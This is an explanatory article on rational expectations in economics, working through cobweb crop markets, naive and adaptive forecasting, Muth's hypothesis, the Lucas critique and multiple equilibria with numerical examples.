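# Rational expectations, the circularity objection, and models of limited foresight

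## How do forecasts of a price change the price?

Rational expectations is the hypothesis in economics that people's forecasts of prices, incomes, interest rates and the like agree, on average, with the predictions of the economist's own model. Muth (1961) proposed it in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* for the price of a single farm commodity. Robert Lucas, Thomas Sargent and others later applied it to whole economies, where it is still the benchmark. Critics object that the hypothesis assumes what it should explain. Prices depend on forecasts, so forecasting a price correctly seems to require knowing what everybody else forecasts, and nobody knows that. The rival theories assume that people forecast with less: a rule of thumb, a record of past prices, a few rounds of reasoning about what others will think, or a view that reaches only a few periods ahead.

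The dispute arises because economic forecasts can alter what they predict. Hommes (2013) points out in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and Almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria* that a gloomy outlook from the president of the European Central Bank may change the chance of a recession, whereas a weather forecast does not change the chance of rain. The simplest example is the market for a single crop, which is where Muth began.

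### A market for one crop

Suppose a crop takes a season to grow and cannot be stored. In spring, farmers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect in autumn. By autumn it is too late to grow more or less, so the price has to move until buyers take the whole harvest.

Two equations describe this. Muth wrote them with every quantity measured as a distance from its equilibrium value. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, use ordinary prices and quantities, which are easier to follow:

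quantity demanded = a − b × price

quantity supplied = c × expected price + weather

Here b is the amount by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one unit, and c is the amount that farmers add to their output when the price they expect rises by one unit. "Weather" stands for any surprise in the harvest, good or bad, and averages out to zero. In autumn the two quantities must be equal:

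a − b × price = c × expected price + weather

Solving for the price gives

price = a/b − (c/b) × expected price − weather/b

or, with shorter names for the constants,

**price = μ + α × expected price + noise, where μ = a/b and α = −c/b.**

The feedback coefficient α is the change in the actual price when the average forecast rises by one unit. In a crop market, α is negative because farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Forecasts affect the price only through their average, so the forecast of one farmer among thousands has a negligible effect.

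Two invented markets will make this concrete. In both, buyers cut their purchases by 2 tonnes for each unit of price. In Market A the farmers add 1 tonne for each unit of expected price, and a is 180, so that α = −0.5 and μ = 90. The farmers in Market B respond three times as strongly. There a is 300, which gives α = −1.5 and μ = 150. Leaving the noise aside:

Market A: price = 90 − 0.5 × expected price

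Market B: price = 150 − 1.5 × expected price

If everyone expects a price of 60, the price is 90 − 30 = 60 in Market A and 150 − 90 = 60 in Market B. The forecast comes true in both markets because it leads to the amount of planting that produces that price. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Setting the forecast equal to the price in the price equation and solving gives μ/(1 − α), which is 90/1.5 in Market A and 150/2.5 in Market B. No other forecast comes true in either market. For example, if everyone in Market A expects 40, the price is 70.

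A forecast of 60 is correct only if the other farmers also expect 60. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) illustrates this with a single well-informed farmer among many who follow a crude rule. If the others in Market A all expect 40, the well-informed farmer should expect 70, and would lose money by planting for 60.

Farmers must also forecast the price before they plant, using only what they know by then. Economists call that knowledge the information set. The conditional expectation is the average of all the possible prices, each weighted by its probability given that information. Suppose the farmers in Market A learn before planting that a blight will destroy 30 tonnes. The loss adds 15 to the price at any given forecast (30 tonnes divided by the buyers' 2 tonnes per unit), so the equation becomes price = 105 − 0.5 × expected price, and the forecast that comes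 true is 70. If the farmers don't know about the blight in advance, they will plant expecting a price of 60, and the actual price will be 75. Their forecast will be off by 15, but they could not have done better on average with the information they had when they planted.

### Expecting last year's price

Nothing so far explains how farmers would arrive at 60. The early writers on crop prices used the simplest rule available, which is that farmers expect the last price they saw. Economists call these naive expectations. Start both markets after a season in which the price was 40:

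| Season | Forecast in A | Price in A | Forecast in B | Price in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 90 | 15 |
| 3 | 55 | 62.5 | 15 | 127.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 58.75 | 127.5 | below zero |

The price settles towards 60 in Market A and swings ever wider in Market B. Each season, the distance between the price and 60 is α times what it was the season before. It runs −20, +10, −5, +2.5 in Market A and −20, +30, −45, +67.5 in Market B. Naive forecasts therefore lead to the equilibrium only if α lies between −1 and 1, which in a crop market means that buyers respond to the price more strongly than farmers do. In Market B, buyers respond less strongly. Farmers bring 3 extra tonnes for each unit rise in the expected price, but buyers take only 2 more for each unit fall in the actual price, so the price has to move one and a half times as far as the forecast did. If α were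 exactly −1, the price would alternate forever between the same two values.

The price in the fourth season is negative only because the supply and demand curves are straight lines. If the price in Market B cannot fall below zero, part of that season's harvest goes to waste. The farmers then expect a price of zero and plant nothing, so the price jumps to 150, and from there the market alternates between 0 and 150. Bao and Duffy note the same kind of two-season cycle, between 0 and 60, for a market with μ = 60 and α = −2. Curved demand and supply functions can also prevent negative prices. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* uses powers of the price, so the price always stays positive. The ratio that matters is then the supply elasticity relative to the demand elasticity, where elasticity is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by one per cent.

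Jan Tinbergen, Henry Schultz and Umberto Ricci each published a version of this analysis in 1930, apparently without knowing of one another's work, according to Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. It is called the "cobweb theorem" because the successive prices and quantities trace a shape like a spider's web on a supply and demand diagram. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, classified the possible paths as continuous, divergent or convergent fluctuation.

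The divergent case also arose in estimates from a real market. In 1925 the American statistician Henry Moore estimated supply and demand for potatoes, and he believed that the market tended back to equilibrium. As Poitras restates them, Moore's estimates put the supply slope at 0.801 and the demand slope at 0.702. That makes α about −1.14, which is below −1 and therefore divergent, and Ricci pointed out that the equilibrium, once broken, would never return. This looked serious during the Depression, and Ezekiel concluded that even perfect competition contains no automatic mechanism that brings resources into full use.

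But the naive rule implies that farmers repeat the same error season after season. When farmers in Market A expect a price below 60, the price turns out above 60, and vice versa. Muth recalled Schultz's remark that such farmers do not learn from experience, though Schultz would not dismiss this as extremely improbable. Naive forecasts with a one-season lag also produce a price peak every second season, whereas Muth reported that peaks in actual commodity prices tend to be more than three production periods apart. He warned against reading too much into this difference, because harvest shocks that persist from one season to the next also lengthen the cycle.

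### Markets that clear on wrong forecasts

Every price in the table clears its market, except the impossible last entry for Market B. Buyers take the whole harvest at 70, 55 and 62.5, even though the farmers forecast the price wrongly each time. Each of these outcomes is a temporary equilibrium, meaning a set of prices and quantities that clears today's markets given whatever forecasts people hold.

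The British economist John Hicks made the idea of temporary equilibrium widely known in *Value and Capital* (1939). He compared it with a stricter idea, intertemporal equilibrium, in which everyone expects the same future prices and all their plans fit together. Hicks credited the stricter idea to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl but not to Friedrich Hayek, who had published on it in English two years earlier, according to *Hayek and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) on the economics blog Uneasy Money. Lindahl had also described a temporary equilibrium method, which Hansson reports he regarded as an ordinary supply-and-demand equilibrium for one period only. By the time Grandmont surveyed the field in *Temporary General Equilibrium Theory* (1977), economists were using this approach to study whole economies. In this approach, people trade at each date and make decisions using expectations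 that depend on what they know of the present and the past.

Temporary equilibrium is useful because an economist who knows the farmers' forecasts can work out the price directly from them, as in the table, without asking whether the forecasts are any good. Hicks later wrote that price expectations are "taken as data", a phrase that Moll (2024) quotes with approval in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*. Moll stresses that taking them as data makes the calculation much easier, because nobody has to search for a fixed point between beliefs and prices. A rational-expectations equilibrium is the special case of a temporary equilibrium in which the forecasts also match the model's predictions. In Markets A and B, without noise, it is the equilibrium in which everybody expects 60.

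### When a higher forecast raises the price

Crop prices depend mainly on sellers' decisions, but in a market for shares or houses the forecasts that matter are mostly those of buyers, and they have the opposite effect. People who expect a higher price want to buy more now, which raises the price, so the feedback coefficient is positive.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, designed a pair of laboratory markets that differ in this respect alone. Apart from a little noise, the rules are:

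crop-like market: price = 60 − 20/21 × (average forecast − 60)

asset-like market: price = 60 + 20/21 × (average forecast − 60)

Both markets have their only fixed point at 60, and in both an error in the average forecast shifts the price by the same amount. If everyone expects 70, the price in the crop-like market comes out at about 50.5, almost 20 below the forecast. In the asset-like market it comes out at about 69.5, so forecasters miss by only half a unit and have hardly any reason to revise their forecasts, although 70 is far from the equilibrium. Hommes calls such forecasts almost self-fulfilling. Under naive expectations both markets approach 60 at the same slow rate, with a gap of 20 taking about fifteen periods to halve. Along the way, the crop-like price alternates between values above and below 60, which makes the forecast errors obvious, while the asset-like price rises slowly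 from 40 to 41 to 42 and looks like a trend.

Positive feedback also occurs outside asset markets. In a simple model of the general price level from Evans and McGough, firms produce less at any given price when the expected price level is higher. The same amount of money is then spent on fewer goods, so prices rise, but by less than people expected. α therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Assets also differ from crops in the forecast horizon, the number of periods ahead that people must predict. Farmers forecast one season ahead. A buyer of shares pays today for a dividend plus whatever the share will fetch tomorrow, so in the standard model that Hommes uses, today's price is the expected sum of the two, divided by one plus the interest rate. With a dividend of 3 and interest at 5 per cent, a share that people expect to sell for 60 is worth 63/1.05 = 60 now. Traders must therefore forecast tomorrow's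 price before they have seen today's, two periods beyond the last price they know. Tomorrow's price will in turn depend on what people then expect the price to be the day after. Heemeijer and colleagues had to remove this difference from their design because, in earlier experiments, it had made it impossible to tell whether the results came from the sign of the feedback or from the longer horizon.

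### The missing equation

The crop market has four unknowns in each season: the quantity demanded, the quantity supplied, the price and the expected price. Demand, supply and the condition that the two be equal give only three equations. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Cobweb Model* therefore adds a fourth, which relates the expected price to past prices.

The choice of that fourth equation can reverse the result. Suppose the farmers in Market B expect the average of the last two prices instead of the last one, while the buyers' demand and the farmers' response to the price they expect stay the same. If the last two prices were both 40, the price again jumps to 90. But the next forecast is now 65 instead of 90, and the prices that follow are roughly 52.5, 43, 78 and 59. The swings eventually die out, and the price settles at 60.

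A model that includes forecasts is incomplete until the economist specifies where the forecasts come from. Muth complained in 1961 that economists had been filling this gap with one formula after another, with little evidence that any of them resembled the way the economy works. One such formula was adaptive expectations, which corrects each forecast by a fraction of the last error.

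## What do adaptive expectations assume, and when do they fail?

Under adaptive expectations, people compare their last forecast with what happened and correct it by part of the error:

**new forecast = old forecast + λ × (actual price − old forecast)**

The gain λ is a number between 0 and 1. A farmer who expected a price of 40 and then saw 90 was wrong by 50. With λ = 0.5, the next forecast is 65. With λ = 1 it is 90, which is the naive forecast, and with λ = 0 the farmer keeps expecting 40 whatever the price.

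To use the rule, a farmer has to remember only the old forecast and the latest price. But the old forecast already contains the earlier prices. Writing it out in terms of those prices gives

forecast = λ × last price + λ(1 − λ) × the price before + λ(1 − λ)² × the price before that + …

The weights add up to one and shrink by the same proportion with each period further back. They start 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 for λ = 0.5 and 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 for λ = 0.25. A smaller gain puts more weight on older prices. The weighted average age of the prices is 1/λ periods, which is two periods for λ = 0.5 and four for λ = 0.25.

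### Three early uses

Phillip Cagan needed such a rule for his 1956 study of hyperinflations. People hold less money when they expect prices to rise, because the money will lose value, but Cagan had no workable measure of what they expected. *Phillips' adaptive expectations formula* (Leeson, 2010) opens with a recollection in which Cagan credits the economist Bill Phillips with the solution. Milton Friedman had mentioned the problem to Phillips, who suggested tying the change in expected inflation to the gap between actual and expected inflation.

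Friedman (1957), in *Consistency of the Permanent Income Hypothesis with Existing Evidence on the Relation*, then applied the rule to household spending. He assumed that people spend a steady share of their "permanent" income, the income they regard as normal, and revise their estimate of it adaptively. In American data for 1905 to 1951, excluding the war years, the best fit put a weight of 0.33 on the current year's income and 0.22 on the previous year's, with an average lag of two and a half years. Cagan's lags were shorter, from about three to twenty months, which Friedman found reassuring because people should adjust faster when prices are changing rapidly. The good fit was not conclusive, because a cruder formula that used only current income and the highest previous income fitted slightly better, although Friedman showed that measurement errors shared by the income and spending figures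 could account for the difference.

The third use was in a model of the crop market, where *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena* (Nerlove, 1958) replaced naive forecasts with the adaptive rule.

### Why caution steadies a crop market

In Market B, where price = 150 − 1.5 × expected price, naive forecasts produce ever wider swings around 60. Suppose the farmers again start by expecting 40, but now correct only half of each error. The price is 90 in the first season, as before. The next forecast is 65 instead of 90, and the price is 52.5. The next two forecasts are 58.75 and 60.3, and the prices are 61.9 and 59.5, so the market has practically settled after four seasons.

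When the forecast is 20 below 60, the price comes out 30 above 60, so the error is 50, or 1 − α = 2.5 times the original gap. The farmers correct a fraction λ of that error. Each season therefore multiplies the gap between the forecast and 60 by

**1 − λ(1 − α)**

which in Market B with λ = 0.5 is 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. The minus sign means that the forecast still overshoots, but by only a quarter of the previous gap. The market settles whenever this factor lies between −1 and 1. In Market B, that holds for any gain below 0.8.

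Cautious updating speeds convergence in some markets but slows it in others. In the asset-like laboratory market, a gap between the price and its equilibrium takes about twenty-nine periods to halve with λ = 0.5, roughly twice as long as under naive forecasts, because people correct only half of each forecast error, and those errors are already small.

Nerlove estimated the factor for three crops over the years 1909 to 1932. According to Poitras, the cotton and corn markets appeared stable, but the wheat market did not. Nerlove suggested that the instability might be limited to the range of prices seen in those years, and concluded that adaptive forecasts make instability less likely without ruling it out. In *A note on expectations and stability*, Arrow and Nerlove (1958) extended the analysis to many connected markets and found conditions under which the whole system is stable. In *Local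 convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, Branch (2002) modeled farmers who choose between rational, naive and adaptive forecasts. Small disturbances can die out in that market too, if the adaptive rule costs nothing to use and gives enough weight to past prices.

### Hogs, cattle and farmers' own forecasts

The cobweb theory owed much of its appeal to the regular rise and fall of farm prices, especially hog prices. But Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler observed in 1935 that hog cycles were too long for the theory to explain. Their study of British pig farming, as Poitras describes it, also undermined the theory's account of how farmers behave. Breeders responded at once to changes in profitability, which depends on costs as well as prices, and Coase and Fowler thought that shifts in demand and the response of foreign producers were probably extremely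 important. Muth pointed out a similar problem with cattle, which would have to take five to seven years to produce for the theory to explain the price chart Ezekiel offered as evidence.

Adaptive expectations do little to help the theory explain long gaps between price peaks. If harvest shocks last only one season, both naive and adaptive forecasts tend to make a high price follow a low one, so peaks come less than three production periods apart on average. Prices drawn at random would peak every three periods on average, because the middle of any three draws is the highest a third of the time. Longer gaps need some other cause, such as shocks that persist.

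Earl Heady and Donald Kaldor reported in 1954 that farmers' average price expectations were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, though individual farmers differed widely. This counts against naive forecasting more than against an adaptive rule with a well-chosen gain. Muth also cited evidence against both rules. When shocks last one season, both rules imply that forecasts and prices in a crop market move in opposite directions, but several studies of reported expectations had found that they move in the same direction.

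### A forecast that never catches up

The adaptive rule fails most clearly when the variable being forecast has a trend. Suppose inflation has been steady at 2 per cent, people forecast it with λ = 0.25, and it then begins to rise by one point every year. In the first year they expect 2 per cent and get 3. In the next three years their forecasts are too low by 1.75, 2.3 and 2.7 points, and the shortfall approaches 4 points. At that size, correcting a quarter of the error raises the forecast by one point a year, so it rises as fast as inflation but never catches up.

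The forecast is permanently 1/λ points too low because it averages figures that are 1/λ years old on average, and inflation has risen by one point in each of those years. If λ is 0.25, anybody who kept a record would see that the forecasts were four points too low every year. Edwin Mills objected in 1961 that an otherwise rational decision-maker would not keep using a method "continuously contradicted by experience" (quoted in Poitras).

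Friedman had already faced a mild version of this problem, because an average of past incomes is always too low when income grows steadily. He corrected for it by building growth of 2 per cent a year into his formula. This correction works only while the trend stays the same. If people learned to add four points to their inflation forecasts, and inflation then began to rise by two points a year, their forecasts would again end up four points too low.

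### The trade-off between inflation and unemployment

This defect mattered for policy because many economists in the 1960s believed that governments could choose between inflation and unemployment. The Phillips curve, named after the same Bill Phillips, relates low unemployment to high inflation. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented it in 1960 as a menu for policymakers. *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2018) notes, however, that Samuelson and Solow also recognised that changing expectations might shift the curve.

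Friedman argued in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) that only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. Workers who see their wages rise may accept more work before they realise that prices have risen too. Once they expect the inflation, unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which depends on how the labour market works and not on the amount of money in circulation.

Suppose expectations are adaptive, with λ again 0.25, and unemployment falls one point below its natural rate for each point of unexpected inflation. If a government raises inflation from 2 to 6 per cent and keeps it there, inflation exceeds expectations by 4 points in the first year, 3 in the second and 2.25 in the third. By the sixth year the gap is less than one point, and unemployment is nearly back where it started. Friedman guessed that the initial effects of higher inflation last two to five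 years, which Mankiw and Reis take as a sign that he had something like adaptive expectations in mind.

If the government raises inflation by one point every year without end, the forecast stays 4 points too low, so unemployment stays 4 points below its natural rate forever. Unlike steady inflation, steadily rising inflation therefore lowers unemployment even in the long run. Humphrey (1986) summed up the adaptive version of the theory by saying that the trade-off lasts only while expectations are adjusting. Under ever-rising inflation, they never finish adjusting. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, point out that this contradicts Friedman's broader claim that monetary policy has no lasting effect on unemployment. They know of nobody who recommended the policy.

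Early tests of Friedman's argument used a similar rule but went wrong for a different reason. Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon each measured expected inflation as a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that added up to one. They found that actual inflation rose by less than one point for each point of measured expected inflation, and concluded that part of the trade-off was permanent. Lucas and Sargent replied that the weights were wrong because inflation had tended to fall back after a rise.

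Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent and half of any departure from that average disappears by the following year. A sensible person would then expect 4 per cent inflation after a year at 6 per cent, and 6 per cent after a year at 10 per cent. An economist who assumes that people expect last year's rate will find that each extra point of assumed expected inflation raises actual inflation by only half a point, even if people build their true expectations fully into wages and prices. The economist would then wrongly conclude that there is a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

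### When the rule is right

Weights on past values that add up to one suit a series whose changes last. Muth worked this out in 1960, before he published his paper on rational expectations. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he started from Friedman's rule and looked for the forecasting problem for which that rule is the best answer.

Adaptive expectations assume that the series being forecast is a random walk observed with noise. A random walk changes by an unpredictable amount each period, and each change is permanent. Suppose a household's normal income follows a random walk, but its actual income each year also includes noise, a windfall or loss that lasts only that year. The household sees the total and cannot tell the two parts apart. Pollock shows in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* that the yearly change in actual income is then this year's permanent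 shock, plus this year's noise, minus last year's noise. Part of any jump therefore tends to reverse the following year, and a household that took the whole jump as permanent would overreact.

How much of a surprise the household should accept depends on the variances of the two kinds of shock (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the permanent shocks have a variance of 0.5, and the household's estimate of its normal income has an error variance of 1 before it sees this year's figure. A surprise is then as likely to come from an error in the estimate as from noise, so the household should move its estimate halfway (λ = 0.5). The new figure cuts the error variance to 0.5, but the next permanent shock raises it back to 1, so the household should move halfway again next year.

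The same reasoning for other variances gives

**λ²/(1 − λ) = variance of permanent shocks / variance of noise**

If the variance of permanent shocks is half that of temporary shocks, the best weight on the latest observation, λ, is 0.5. If the ratio is 0.05, the best λ is 0.2. As the temporary shocks disappear, λ approaches 1, so the best forecast for a pure random walk is the naive one, which repeats the latest value. Friedman's weight of 0.33 on current income would be right if the variance of permanent shocks to income were about a sixth of the variance of temporary ones.

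The result also depends on the household having no other way to tell the two kinds of shock apart. People apparently could tell them apart in the Great Depression. Friedman's equation predicted too little spending in 1936 and 1937 because its estimate of normal income still gave weight to the low incomes of the early 1930s. Friedman's explanation was that people had recognised the Depression as exceptional, which his equation had no way to take into account.

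In a crop market, the best gain also depends on how the farmers' own forecasts affect the price. Muth showed in 1961 that if every shock to supply is permanent, the rational forecast is again an average of past prices with steadily shrinking weights, and its gain is λ = 1/(1 − α). That is two thirds in Market A and 0.4 in Market B. Suppose a plant disease cuts every future harvest in Market B by 25 tonnes. The price equation becomes price = 162.5 − 1.5 × expected price, and farmers who still expect 60 get 72.5. Correcting 40 per cent of that error raises their forecast to 65, the new equilibrium. If the disease lasts for only one season, the right gain in either market is zero, because farmers should still expect a price of 60 next season.

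Nerlove had used the same kind of average to estimate how strongly farmers respond to prices, treating λ as a separate number to estimate from the data. In Muth's version, λ follows from the slopes of supply and demand and from how long shocks last. A policy that changed any of these would also change the forecasting rule, which is the core of what economists later called the Lucas critique.

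## What does the rational-expectations hypothesis claim?

Muth hypothesized in 1961 that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Firms with the same information may forecast differently, but their forecasts are spread around what the model predicts from that information. He called such expectations "rational", though he meant to describe what firms do, not what they should do. Moll suggests that "model-consistent" may be the better name.

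Muth wrote that the hypothesis makes three claims. First, information is scarce, and the economy generally does not waste it. Second, how people form expectations depends on how the economy works, so no single formula suits every market. Third, publishing a forecast has no substantial effect unless it contains inside information, because people already expect roughly what the theory predicts.

He made clear that firms need not do calculations resembling the economist's equations, predict perfectly, or agree with one another. Disagreement hardly affects the price as long as the individual errors are not strongly correlated, because high and low forecasts then cancel out in the average.

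### A harvest that farmers can partly predict

Muth measured every quantity as a distance from its normal value, which removes the constant from the crop market's price equation:

price = −(c/b) × expected price − shock/b

As before, b and c are the responses of buyers and farmers, and a positive shock is a good harvest. Suppose now that growing conditions tend to persist, so that 60 per cent of one season's shock carries over to the next:

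shock = 0.6 × last season's shock + new surprise

Muth allowed for any pattern of persistence, and the lecture notes *Rational Expectations* solve this simple case. Take Market A, where b = 2 and c = 1, after a season in which the harvest was 10 tonnes above normal. Farmers do not know the new surprise when they plant, so the model's prediction is the average of the price over all possible surprises. The hypothesis sets the farmers' expected price equal to that average:

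expected price = −(c/b) × expected price − expected shock/b

Collecting the terms in the expected price gives

**expected price = −expected shock/(b + c)**

The expected shock is 0.6 × 10 = 6 tonnes, so the rational forecast is −6/3 = −2 relative to the normal price. The normal price in Market A is 60, so farmers should expect 58.

To check this, suppose farmers expect −2. They plant 2 tonnes less than usual, so the harvest is on average 4 tonnes above normal instead of 6, and the price is 4/2 = 2 below normal, as they expected. If they expect the normal price instead, they plant the usual amount, the harvest is on average 6 tonnes above normal, and the price is −3. Expecting −3 is also wrong, because they then plant 3 tonnes less and the price is only −1.5.

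The actual price will usually differ from −2 because of the new surprise. Each unexpected tonne lowers the price by 1/2, but each expected tonne lowers it by only 1/3, because farmers who expect it plant less.

Farmers who always expected 60 would also be right on average over many seasons, since good and bad harvests balance out. But their forecasts would be too high after every good harvest and too low after every bad one. Rational expectations require the forecast error to average zero after any event the farmers could have observed before planting, not just over many seasons.

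Rational forecasts also vary less than prices do. In this market the variance of the forecasts is a fifth of the variance of the prices, because most price changes come from surprises. Muth used this to explain why firms' reported forecasts tended to understate later changes, a pattern that might otherwise look like a mistake.

Muth's second model added dealers who store the crop when they expect its price to rise. Storage spreads the effect of one bad harvest over several seasons, so high prices tend to follow high prices. In this model, price peaks come between three and four production periods apart on average, which is closer to the actual gaps than the cobweb theory's prediction. Muth thought the only real test of the hypothesis was whether it explained such facts better than rival theories.

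### From a single forecast to a forecasting rule

The forecast of −2 is correct for one season only. To forecast every season, farmers need a rule that relates the price to the last harvest. Suppose they believe that the price will on average be w times last season's shock. Putting this belief into the price equation gives an actual average price of

−(0.3 + 0.5w) × last season's shock

If the farmers ignore the last harvest (w = 0), the price moves by −0.3 for each tonne of last season's shock. If they expect it to move by −0.3 per tonne, it actually moves by −0.15. Their expectation is correct only if it is −0.2.

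Economists use "perceived law of motion" for the rule that people believe in and "actual law of motion" for the rule that results when they act on that belief. QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior* defines a rational-expectations equilibrium as a fixed point of the mapping from the perceived law to the actual law. In Market A the mapping turns one number into another, but in a model of a whole economy it turns one function into another. Each function gives tomorrow's prices and quantities for every possible state of the economy today.

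Muth could work with averages because the demand and supply curves in his model are straight lines, but many decisions depend on more than the average. A warehouse that pays for itself only when the price exceeds 80 never does so if the price is always 60, but it may be a good investment if the price is equally likely to be 20 or 100. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Lucas and Prescott, 1971) therefore assumes that the prices firms anticipate and the prices that occur have the same probability distribution at every future date.

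Their model describes an industry of many small firms that invest in capacity while demand shifts at random. They proved that this industry has exactly one equilibrium, the investment plan that maximises the total value of the output to buyers minus the cost of investment. An economist can therefore find it by solving a single maximisation problem, without the seemingly hopeless task of searching for a fixed point among all possible beliefs about all future prices. In return, they "surrender, in advance, any hope" of explaining how firms turn information into forecasts.

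Lucas (1972), in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money*, built a model economy on the same principle. Its people live for two periods, working when young, selling what they produce for money, and spending the money when old. Trade takes place in two separate markets, and the young see only the price in their own. A high price may mean that few others are selling there, in which case the money they earn will buy a lot next period and extra work is worthwhile. It may also mean that the government has issued more money, in which case next period's prices will be high too and extra work gains them nothing.

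The young cannot tell which has happened, but Lucas assumed that they know the correct probabilities. They therefore work somewhat harder whenever the price is high, so an unexpected increase in the money supply raises output, while an increase that everybody knows about raises only prices. Lucas thus derived a Phillips curve from the assumption that people make the best possible use of what they know. A government that tried to exploit this curve systematically would fail.

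Economists came to call this policy ineffectiveness. In the encyclopedia entry *Rational Expectations*, Sargent stresses that it applies only to policies that work solely by causing forecast errors. A tax change alters what people gain from working or investing, so it can have an effect even if everyone expects it.

### What happens when the policy changes?

In the 1970s, economists routinely tested proposed policies on large statistical models estimated from past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these tests were invalid. The equations in such models describe people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and those expectations depend on the policy. A new policy therefore changes the equations used to evaluate it.

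One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. Suppose a new machine costs 100, interest is 14 per cent a year, and a machine loses 15 per cent of its value each year through wear. Using the machine for a year and then selling it costs a firm 14 + 15 = 29. The government then introduces a credit that pays 10 per cent of the price of every new machine. If firms believe that the credit is permanent, new and used machines both become a tenth cheaper, and a year's use costs 26.1, which is 2.9 less than before.

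Now suppose the credit comes and goes. Firms know that it stays off for five years on average and lasts for one year when it comes on.

- In a year without the credit, a firm pays 100. There is a one in five chance that new machines will cost only 90 next year, which would also lower the value of used ones. A machine bought today will sell for 83.3 on average. With interest, the year's use costs 114 − 83.3 = 30.7.
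- In a year with the credit, the firm pays 90, or 102.6 with interest, and can sell the used machine for 85 once the credit has ended. The year's use costs 17.6.

The temporary credit cuts the cost by 13.1, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one, because firms hurry to buy while it lasts. A model that treats every credit as permanent would miss most of this effect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had made that assumption in work that Lucas considered among the best of its kind. Lucas conceded that the ratio would probably be smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust their stock of machines.

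Lucas thought the old models' short-term forecasts were good and improving, and he did not object to using the models for that purpose. But he argued that an economist can predict how people will respond to a policy only if the economist and the people have the same view of it. On this view, economists should compare stable, well-understood rules, because nobody can say in advance how people will interpret a series of improvised measures. Lucas wrote that he was not attributing to people "unnatural powers" of working out a new policy at once.

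Economists usually calculate the effect of a reform as the difference between an equilibrium in which the old rule lasts forever and one in which the new rule does. QuantEcon points out that this is inconsistent with rational expectations, because if the government could change the rule, people should have allowed for that possibility before it did. Lucas's figure of 4.5 avoids the problem because it applies to an economy where firms already know how often the credit comes and goes. He noted that it does not measure the effect of introducing such a system for the first time.

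### Beliefs with no free parameters

The market and the weather determine how rational farmers respond, so the economist can't choose that response to fit the data, as she can the adaptive gain λ. In Market A, rational farmers change their forecast by −0.6/(2 + 1) = −0.2 for each tonne of last season's shock. An economist can estimate the three numbers in that fraction from buyers' purchases and farmers' planting and harvest records, then check whether the price moves by −0.2. Such a link between the numbers in different equations is called a cross-equation restriction. If the price moves by −0.3 instead, either the farmers are ignoring the last harvest or some other part of the model is wrong.

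Lucas described the effect of these restrictions at a 2011 panel discussion, published as *Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young 2013). Earlier models had so many free parameters that economists could reconcile almost any of them with the data. With the restrictions, he said, "anything that you wrote was going to get rejected right away". For instance, Irving Fisher's theory that interest rates follow expected inflation had seemed to fit well, but it failed once Sargent imposed the restrictions. Lucas also said of the 1972 model that "basically it didn't work", because it could not explain why prices are slow to adjust. He did not regard this as a failure of Muth's idea. Economists cannot tell from a rejected restriction alone whether the forecasts or the rest of the model are at fault.

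### When more than one forecast comes true

The hypothesis removes free parameters only if the model has a single equilibrium. Market A has one, but models in which today's outcome depends on what people expect of tomorrow may have many. The simplest such model is

**y(t) = a × E[y(t+1)] + x(t)**

Here y(t) is, for example, a price in period t, E[y(t+1)] is the value people expect for the next period given what they know now, and x(t) stands for outside influences. For a share price when the interest rate is 5 per cent, a is 1/1.05 and x(t) is the expected dividend divided by 1.05.

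The same equation will hold tomorrow and the day after, so we can substitute it into itself. Doing this twice gives

y(t) = x(t) + a × E[x(t+1)] + a² × E[x(t+2)] + a³ × E[y(t+3)]

If a is between −1 and 1 and y stays within fixed bounds, repeating the substitution shrinks the last term towards zero. Only the outside influences are left, so there is exactly one bounded solution. For a share that pays a dividend of 3 every year, that solution is a price of 60.

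Without the condition that y is bounded, other prices are also consistent with rational expectations. A buyer will pay 61 for the share if next year's price is 61.05, because 61.05 plus the dividend of 3 is 5 per cent more than 61. The year after, the price must be about 61.10. The gap above 60 grows by 5 per cent a year and exceeds 130 after a century, yet nobody makes a forecast error. QuantEcon derives similar bubbles in the general price level. Suppose the money supply is fixed and people hold less money when they expect prices to rise. The price level could then stay at 1 forever, or it could rise from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and so on, only because everyone expects it to.

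When the absolute value of a is greater than 1, there are many solutions even if y must stay bounded. Let a = 2 and x = 0. One solution is that y is always zero. For another, suppose someone tosses a coin in public each period, and everyone believes that y will be half its previous value, plus 1 for heads or minus 1 for tails. If y is 1 today, they expect 0.5 tomorrow, and the equation gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the belief is correct. y always stays between −2 and 2. If a is exactly 1 and x is zero, any constant value of y is a solution.

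The coin toss affects y only because people expect it to. Economists call such an irrelevant signal a sunspot. *The Spectral Approach to Linear Rational Expectations Models* (2020) shows that every solution of a linear model is one particular solution plus a sunspot component, which may be zero.

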